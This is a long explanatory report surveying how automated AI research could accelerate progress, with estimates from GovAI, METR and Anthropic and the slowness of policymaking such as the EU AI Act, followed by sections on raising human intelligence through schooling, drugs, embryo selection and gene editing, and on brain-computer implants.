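| *r* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 29 months | about 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
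| 1.5 | 2.4 months | 23 days | about 2 years 2 months |

After ten doublings, the software would be about a thousand times as efficient.

The first doubling would probably be quicker than that, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it employs people. GovAI estimates the number from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A model uses about half a million tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day, so this capacity would equal 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Eth and Davidson guess that software might then double every month or two. But the estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computation than today's models. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of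 them would do the work of a few thousand people.

A high *r* does not cause an explosion by itself. The chip industry achieved 21 doublings with an eighteenfold increase in effort, which corresponds to an *r* of about 5. Chip progress did not explode, because people supplied most of the effort, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers.

### Estimates of r

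GovAI takes its values from Ho and Whitfill, who compared the rate of progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90 per cent ranges are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

GovAI calculates from the central estimates that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last.

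This is a little faster than the simple model predicts. The averages that GovAI uses give an *r* of about 1.4, for which each doubling in the simple model takes 82 per cent as long as the last. The speeds differ because GovAI's figures imply that doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as much progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles progress, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. If it exactly doubled progress and *r* were the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, but the conclusion would not change.

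A bigger worry is that all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. If researchers found better methods mainly because they could run ever larger experiments, then gains attributed to their work came from chips, and *r* would be lower with the chips held fixed. For this reason, Eth and Davidson cut their best guess from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. Most estimates also err in the other direction by leaving out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as giving it better tools. Eventually *r* must fall below 1, because there is a limit to how much any software can get out of a given chip.

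Long training runs, which can take three months or more, could also slow progress, but GovAI found no direct evidence of how much. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains why the effect might be large. Somebody has to design, train and start using a new system before it can help to build the next, and Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". The usual equations leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord proves that, however large each improvement is, capability cannot become infinite by any particular date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

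Developers could shorten training runs somewhat. Eth and Davidson suggest that if training became 30 times as efficient, a company might use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system ten times as large.

Ord's result rules out AI reaching an infinite level, but AI could still improve too fast for humans to supervise. In one of his examples, each generation adds the square of the current level, so a level of 1 rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If each generation takes three months, that growth would take one year.

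### What has happened so far

Nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so these calculations describe a hypothetical situation. The evidence is about how close companies are to full automation and whether progress has sped up as they get closer.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure is AI's share of the work rather than how much it speeds up research. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest as before, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, by the same limit that applied to Licklider's partnership. But AI also helps with much of the rest. GovAI reports that by May, AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved.

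METR, which tests AI models independently of the companies that build them, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (mostly in software) at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held, they would reach a full working month in a little over nine months, but they would still fail half of those month-long tasks, and someone would have to find out which ones.

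AI models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evidence GovAI collects on AI's ability to do research is mixed. One automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The feedback model assumes that AI systems can do all of this work. If people still have to do part of it, they will limit how fast the research can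 go.

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and went through internal data. They tracked the company's models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When they included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

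In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

A twofold acceleration does not reveal whether *r* is above 1, because research gets faster whenever AI takes over more of it, even if *r* is low. Whether *r* is above or below 1 would show only once AI did all the research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *r* determines whether the acceleration would keep compounding after full automation.

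*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, before the latest figures were available. Most described the same path, from models that are very good at writing code to models that do AI research, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would come next. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see the best systems earlier but also have more incentive to believe in them. Only about one in seven of the people invited agreed to an interview, and those with strong views may have been more likely to accept.

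New figures may not resolve the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in July 2025 at which people with strong views expected either rapid automation or an early plateau. The two sides made different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same data could fit both views. For example, someone who thinks research depends mostly on knowing what to try next can accept every figure about coding and still expect a plateau. METR's attempt to get useful new tests from the models bears on that assumption more than the time horizons do, and so far the results favour the sceptics.

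### A century of technology in a decade

If AI research did take off, most people would feel the effects through other technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They base this on rates of growth. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems do grows more than 500 times as fast as the amount people do. AI's share is small to begin with, so it barely affects the total until it catches up with the human share. After that, the total grows at AI's rate.

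This change could be abrupt. If human effort grows by 4 per cent a year, 500 times that rate is 2,000 per cent, which makes AI's effort 21 times as large each year. If AI's effort started at a thousandth of the human effort, it would be about 40 per cent as large after two years, and people might reasonably see it as a useful supplement. After three years it would be eight times as large. The starting point is invented, and AI systems that all share the same weakness would not be equivalent to a varied community of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be uneven, because slow or expensive experiments would hold some fields back.

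One thought experiment shows how faster technological progress would affect decisions by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon less than four years later. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after that. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and on the submarine B-59, Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

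If people also thought and acted ten times as fast, the same events would happen, only sooner. The danger comes from speeding up technology alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments would still have a century to respond to a century of inventions, but would do about a tenth as much work in that time.

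### How long a decision takes

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large and contested decision takes at present. These were its main steps:

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2022 | National governments agree on their position | 20 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | 26 |
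| December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a deal | 32 |
| May 2024 | Governments give final approval | 37 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | The first bans take effect | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models take effect | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |

Politicians took half of the 64 months to agree on what the law should say. Final approval and preparation time for companies and regulators took up the rest. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

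If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double about 18 times between the proposal and enforcement of a law that takes 64 months. This is an illustration and not a forecast. After 18 doublings, a time horizon of 27 hours would reach tasks that take a skilled person more than 3,000 working years, which is too long to time anyone doing them. There were fewer doublings between the AI Act's proposal and its enforcement, because progress used to be slower. With a doubling every seven months until the end of 2023 and every 3.6 months since, the total is about 13.

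Slow lawmakers can still respond to events while a bill is unfinished. The Commission's proposal contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and lawmakers added such rules to the bill during negotiations. After the vote, any response to later events has to wait for an amendment, or for a regulator with the power to adjust the details.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that is already becoming outdated. If training efficiency doubles every six months, the computing needed to match the abilities of a model at the threshold fell to a sixteenth in the two years between the Act's entry into force and its enforcement against these models. The Commission can change the threshold, or single out a model below it, without a new law, but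 to do so in time it has to know what models below the threshold can do.

Some delays come from scheduling rather than disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the American drug regulator's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. This rule is reasonable when a month's delay matters little.

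Governments can also act in days. The Cuban missile crisis lasted about 13 days, in which AI time horizons would grow by about 9 per cent at the current rate. Kennedy could move quickly because he already commanded the armed forces and did not have to wait for a vote in Congress or a deal between 27 countries.

The two decisions were of different kinds, so the comparison does not show that Europe could have finished in 13 days. Someone who already has the power to act can use it quickly, but making a rule for a whole industry requires agreement on what the rule should be. The quick route skips most of the debate that might reveal a mistake, and it gives very few people a great deal of power. For most uses of AI, the slow route may be fast enough if adoption takes as long as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. That is least likely for research inside AI companies, where a new system can start work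 as soon as it is ready.

Governments could decide in advance what they will do if AI progress passes a certain threshold. GovAI recommends this because it expects an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking. The difficulty is then recognizing when this has happened. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold. It applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. In a stock market filing in early November, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Later that week, Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

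METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Anthropic and METR both had access to internal data that governments mostly lack. Governments may have even less information about future models. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for their own use, and only four expected companies to release them publicly.

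## Raising intelligence through drugs and genes

Slow institutions would be less of a handicap if the people who run them could think better. Biological methods of raising intelligence range from pills that work within an hour to genetic changes that would take a generation to have an effect. In general, the methods with the largest potential gains are the furthest from use.

### School and stimulants

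Education is the best-tested way to raise intelligence. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people. They found that an extra year of education raised IQ by about one to five points, as summarised in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*.

The size of the gain from schooling depends on the kind of study. Schools admit children by date of birth, so some start a year before others who are only weeks younger, and studies comparing the two groups found that the extra year added 5.23 IQ points. Studies of laws that kept pupils in school longer found a gain of 2.06 points for each added year. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, district by district. More than 100,000 men later took intelligence tests on entering military service, and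 one analysis of their scores found an unusually large gain of 3.7 points for each added year of schooling.

For higher education the estimate is only 1.20 points a year, and *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions even that. Intelligence tests are imprecise, so if two people get the same score at 18 and only one goes to university, that person was probably a little brighter than the score showed. A later test may then show a difference that university did not cause.

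The gains from schooling may also be narrower than an IQ score suggests. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* concludes that education improves particular skills rather than general ability. Still, the gains are large compared with what genes can currently predict. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) reports that, among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, two years of schooling made more difference than the inequalities linked to their polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. But rich countries already send nearly all children to school for more than ten years, so they have already made most of the gains this method offers.

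Stimulants have at most a small effect on healthy adults' mental performance. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in which healthy adults took a stimulant before mental tests. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, raised performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, these gains would be about three and two points, but the tests measured abilities such as attention and recall rather than IQ, and the effect wears off within hours.

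Stimulants may not make hard problems easier. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people puzzles in which they had to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On stimulants, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but they were no better at finding the best one, and their choices were less well directed. A stimulant might keep an official awake through a crisis without improving the official's decisions.

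Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls drugs for raising intelligence "weaksauce" and gives an evolutionary reason to expect little of them. If a simple change to the brain made people smarter without any drawback, natural selection would probably have spread it already. This rule, Algernon's law, has exceptions. For example, a brain that burned more energy would have raised the risk of starvation in a famine, but that drawback matters little where food is plentiful.

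### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already use genetics to try to have a more intelligent child. The process has five steps:

1. Geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or years of education, and estimate the effect of each variant.
2. They combine these effects into a polygenic score.
3. Doctors collect eggs from the mother, fertilise them in a laboratory and let the embryos grow for several days. This is in vitro fertilisation (IVF).
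4. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates the score.
5. The parents pick the embryo with the highest score, and doctors transfer it to the womb.

Nobody alters any DNA, so the parents could have had the same child by chance.

To estimate the expected gain, suppose a score explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ. Embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variance of the population, so the variance in their predicted IQ is about 5 per cent of the population's variance in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of ten embryos should be about 5.2 points above their average.

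Doubling the number of embryos to 20 would raise this to 6.3 points, and doubling the variance the score explains would raise it to 7.3. Better prediction therefore helps more than extra embryos.

Published estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ differ mainly because they assume polygenic scores of different accuracy. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) set out to estimate how far selection might eventually go. They assumed a spread of 7.5 points among embryos, which would require a score that explains half the variance in IQ. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) used the scores available at the time. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev considered both existing scores and the best he thought the usual methods could produce. Two American companies have since made their own predictions.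 *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* covered Herasight's launch in 2025, and Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports the figures that Nucleus published in September 2026.

| Estimate | Variance in IQ explained | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (hypothetical) | 11.5, from ten embryos |
| Karavani and colleagues | scores of 2019 | about 2.5 |
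| Gusev, existing score | 4.9% | 3.6, from ten embryos (by the sum above) |
| Gusev, best possible score | 14% | 6, from ten embryos |
| Herasight | not stated | 6 to 9 |
| Nucleus | 19% | 7.2, from ten embryos |

Nucleus also gives a figure of 14.3 points, but that is the difference between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents would gain that much only if they would otherwise have picked the worst.

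The company's 19 per cent is above Gusev's supposed maximum of 14. Measurement error may explain part of the gap, because a short, imprecise test understates the link between genes and ability. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) corrects for this and finds a correlation of about 0.45 between a new score and underlying ability within families, or about 20 per cent of the variance. The higher figures are therefore plausible, but they depend on correctly estimating how imprecise the tests are.

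### Why parents would gain less

Some scores partly predict a child's surroundings. Children of graduates inherit their parents' DNA and often grow up with many books at home, so variants that are common among graduates can look useful even if they do nothing. Comparing siblings removes most of this effect. Emily Merchant, a historian of science quoted by UC Davis, says that a score for educational attainment explained about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. The new score for cognitive ability keeps 88 per cent of its effect within families, so the gain would be only 12 per cent smaller. Among African Americans, the score's effect was about a third weaker.

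Losses during IVF reduce the gain further. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* explains that published estimates typically assume doctors transfer the top-scoring embryo, but many transfers fail and the parents then use the next one. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, the expected gain from ten embryos in the example falls from 5.2 points to about 3.8. With five embryos, which is more realistic for many couples, it falls from 3.9 to 2.2. Gwern's *Embryo selection* modelled the losses at every stage in two groups of real patients and found gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points, though it used an older and weaker score.

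Parents who choose an embryo for its intelligence score may also have to pass over the one that looks most likely to develop, which clinics normally choose. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* found that differences in score between embryos were usually modest even for breast cancer, whose genetics are better understood than those of intelligence.

An average gain is a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. The company's average gain of 7.2 points could still be right. With a score accurate enough to produce that gain, the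 higher-scoring of two embryos would turn out more intelligent in about 64 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. All these figures come from models and from data on adults, because nobody has yet measured the intelligence of children whose parents selected them this way.

Embryo selection would do little to improve society's ability to make decisions unless many more people used IVF. About one in 40 American births results from IVF. If all those children gained five IQ points, and were otherwise typical, the number of people in their generation with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 5 per cent.

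American law does not stop parents from selecting embryos for predicted IQ, though doctors discourage it. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (2025) concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use, even to screen for disease risk. Its ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), says that nobody should use the screening to select for nonmedical traits. According to an opinion piece from Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard of accuracy, and little compels companies to reveal which studies they rely on. Britain's fertility regulator licenses embryo testing only for serious inherited conditions.

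### Editing many genes

Embryo selection is limited to the gene combinations that two parents happen to produce. For gains of 30 IQ points or more, scientists would have to edit the genes or repeat the selection many times.

Gene editing is hard because intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. If each edit added 0.2 points, a hypothetical but reasonable figure, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. Scientists would also need to know which variants affect intelligence. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to a child together, so a genetic score can use one as a marker for its neighbour. This works for choosing an embryo, which inherits both, but editing only the marker would have no effect on intelligence.

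In 2026 researchers at Columbia University used base editors, which change single letters of DNA, to edit two targets at once in human embryos. Older CRISPR methods cut both strands of DNA, whereas a base editor only nicks one (The New York Times, 2026). One target was PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and the other was a pair of haemoglobin genes. Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, tested 25 cells and found the intended change in both copies of PCSK9 in 76 per cent of them. The rates for the haemoglobin genes were 52 and 68 per cent.

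Those rates are impressive for one or two edits but far too low for 75. If every edit had an independent 76 per cent chance of success, ten would all succeed in about 6 per cent of cells, and 75 in about one cell in a billion. A partly edited embryo might still benefit, so this is not a strict limit. The bigger obstacle is safety:

- Seven of the nine embryos that the team checked for this at the PCSK9 gene were mosaics, meaning that their cells carried different versions of the gene. A test on a few cells of such an embryo can't tell parents what the rest contain.
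- None of the 19 embryos that received the editor in the form of RNA got past the first few cell divisions. When the team injected it as a protein, 8 of 25 developed further.
- The June version of the study reported no large deletions of DNA. By the time *Nature* published the work in September, the team had found some, though far fewer than with older CRISPR methods.

Dieter Egli, who led the study, said that it was "currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). He thinks the results will discourage misuse. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes other scientists' worry that the United States is becoming more accepting of edits meant to enhance embryos. Since 2015,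 Congress has used yearly spending laws to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Britain bans the practice.

### Selecting in the laboratory and editing adults

Benson-Tilsen has more hope for a method called iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and it shuffles the parents' genes. Scientists would make cells go through meiosis in a dish, keep those with the best scores, combine them and repeat the process. They could run through many generations of selection in months, without a child being born in between.

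He estimates that this could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations for very roughly $100,000. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ has a correlation of about a third with it, so raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. At that accuracy, he would need to raise the score by about 21 standard deviations to reach his target of seven standard deviations of ability. But geneticists fitted these scores to ordinary people, and nobody knows whether the effects would still add up in a genome unlike any that has ever existed.

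The method does not exist yet in humans. Egg and sperm cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active in the embryo, and scientists don't fully know which pattern a healthy child needs or how to produce it in a lab-grown cell. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck. Researchers have bred live mice from lab-grown eggs, but no child has been born that way. Lab-grown eggs would also give ordinary embryo selection more embryos to choose from. A Herasight speaker calls them a priority for this reason, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. With the 10 per cent score in the example, the best of 1,000 embryos would be about 11 points above average, only twice the gain from choosing the best of ten.

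Editing the brains of adults would avoid working with embryos and waiting for children to grow up. In 2025 doctors used a customised base editor to treat a baby with a potentially lethal disorder, but it targeted the liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain. An editor for intelligence would have to get into a large share of the brain's billions of cells without damaging their DNA. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, so changing them later might have no effect. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Nobody has tried to raise a person's intelligence in this way.

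### The wait for a generation to grow up

Every method that starts with an embryo has the same delay. A child conceived in December 2026 would be ready to do research at 20 to 25, between 2047 and 2052. If AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, as Kokotajlo thinks more likely than not, that child will be less than two years old. Erdil considers such an early date unlikely, but even if AI reached that level 15 years later, the child would still be too young to do research.

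Benson-Tilsen, who expects there to be enough time, doesn't think anyone can justify confidence that AI will come soon. His case requires only a fair chance that AI will be slow to arrive. If there were a one-in-five chance that superhuman AI would take more than 25 years, there would be the same chance that enhanced researchers would arrive in time. Starting earlier would improve those odds, and a pause in AI development would improve them further. This is a reasonable argument for doing the research, but a weak one for relying on it. It also leaves open whether more intelligent people would make AI safer or merely build it faster.

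Little philanthropic money goes to this work. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives grants to reduce the largest risks to humanity, planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on human self-enhancement and empowerment. Benson-Tilsen, one of the people recommending grants, gives priority to methods that could produce geniuses over those with small effects, because small effects tend not to add up. For example, two doses of a stimulant don't work twice as well as one. Companies attract investors with products they can sell now. Nucleus has backing from Founders Fund, an investment firm linked to Peter Thiel. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reported that Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence in December 2026.

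AI might speed up the biology by helping to work out which variants matter, or which chemical marks a lab-grown egg needs. Suppose it would take 15 years to make repeated selection safe and another 20 for the first children to grow up. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the total would fall only from 35 years to 21 and a half, because the children would still take 20 years to grow up. There is also a risk that AI able to do such research would already be the kind that the children were supposed to help control. Faster research could benefit a treatment for adults much more, since the patients could start work as soon as the treatment proved safe.

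## Connecting brains to computers

An adult can start using an implant soon after surgery, so there would be no need to wait for a generation of enhanced children to grow up. If a faster connection to computers made people better at steering technology, the benefit might come within years. So far, though, companies and universities have tested implants almost entirely on people who have lost the ability to move or speak.

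### How an implant reads the brain

In many people with paralysis, the part of the brain that controls movement still works, but its signals no longer reach the muscles. When someone who can't speak tries to, their brain produces activity that electrodes can pick up. Researchers ask the person to attempt a chosen set of words or movements, and train a program to recognise the pattern of activity that goes with each. For speech, the program typically estimates which sounds the person was attempting, and a language model then works out the most likely words. A computer can show these as text or read them aloud.

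Neuralink uses a surgical robot to insert flexible threads of electrodes into the brain and connects them to an implant in the skull, as Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, explains. Other teams lay electrodes on the brain's surface. These pick up the combined activity of many neurons, so losing a few should matter less, according to *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*. (ALS, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, is a disease that gradually paralyses people.)

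Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. That can be enough to control a cursor, but thoughts are spread over much more of the brain. Aleph is developing a scanner that sends ultrasound through the skull to map blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. The scanner could cover far more of the brain without surgery, but blood flow takes seconds to respond, which is slow for conversation.

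### Speech and cursor speeds

The slow link Vinge imagined for stroke patients in 1993 would carry 100 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count about one bit per character of English, because much of the language is predictable. At five characters per word, an expert typing 120 words a minute produces about 10 bits per second.

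The same conversion can be used to compare implants. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system from the BrainGate research group, in which users try to move their fingers as if typing. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* follows a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) compares Neuralink's first speech result, from October 2026, with earlier academic ones. Each row below describes one person, and the figures in the last column don't account for errors.

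| System | Words per minute | Word errors | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, typing | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Stanford, speech (2023) | 62 | 23.8% | 5.2 |
| University of California, Davis, speech at home (2026) | 56 | under 1% in formal tests | 4.7 |
| Neuralink, speech (2026) | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |

A team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words a minute in 2023, slightly faster than Neuralink's result. Accuracy has improved more than speed. If errors were independent, the Stanford system would get at least one word wrong in about 95 per cent of 11-word sentences, and Neuralink's in about 48 per cent.

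The Davis participant provides the best evidence that an implant can work in daily life. He used his for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. He rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute comes from one participant's first week. The company has not published a full paper, and 江流川 points out that it's unclear whether the figure was an average or a peak, or whether the participant chose the words. The study is meant to include about six people, and its main measure is how many suffer harm from the device or the surgery within 12 months, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026).

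Cursor control has come closer to normal speed. In 2017 a volunteer in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several Neuralink participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of able-bodied people with a mouse. One passed 10 in his first week. Ten bits per second is like picking the correct target from 1,024 equally likely ones every second.

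Scores from different tests are hard to compare. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed only about 5 to 6 bits per second with an ordinary mouse and less than 0.5 with Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery.

Musk has predicted that Neuralink will beat the record by orders of magnitude. Going from 3.7 to just over 10 bits per second took nine years, a gain of less than threefold. *Think Fast*, from the rival company Paradromics, reports more than 200 bits per second, but this is a benchmark of the device and doesn't show that a patient can make choices at that rate.

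### Where the trials stand

Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. In November 2026 it announced that the American drug regulator had approved the first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that can lead to permission to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies of device control and speech, and an upcoming study of restoring vision, which follows a first visual implant in a blind cat.

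Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant had used an implant to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone. Conversation is a harder test than reading sentences from a screen, because researchers don't know beforehand what she will say.

Merge Labs, Altman's company, is at a much earlier stage and has no speeds or error rates from patients to compare with these. It hopes to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue, partly by using ultrasound. Others are trying similar methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with ultrasound.

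### Why writing is harder than reading

Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it. A program that reads the brain can work with a poor signal, because it can guess an unclear word from the rest of the sentence, and the user can see a wrong guess and try again. To write information, engineers would need to know which pattern of activity corresponds to seeing a face or understanding a contract, and then produce it in the right neurons without disturbing nearby ones. Training examples are also harder to get. Researchers can ask a patient to attempt the word "water" a hundred times, but the patient can't produce the pattern for an idea they don't have yet.

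Vinge expected simple links to work because people could learn to use them even if the electrodes were not placed precisely. He thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of the visual system and placed an enormous number of electrodes very precisely. Zheng and Meister put the nerve's capacity at up to 100 million bits per second, based on a million fibres each carrying 50 signals a second at two bits per signal.

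That capacity has been hard to use. For decades, companies tried to restore sight by sending signals from a video camera to electrodes in the eye. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that every patient was still legally blind and that the main companies had gone out of business. But in a trial reported in 2025, most patients who had lost their central vision could read letters again with a newer implant, PRIMA.

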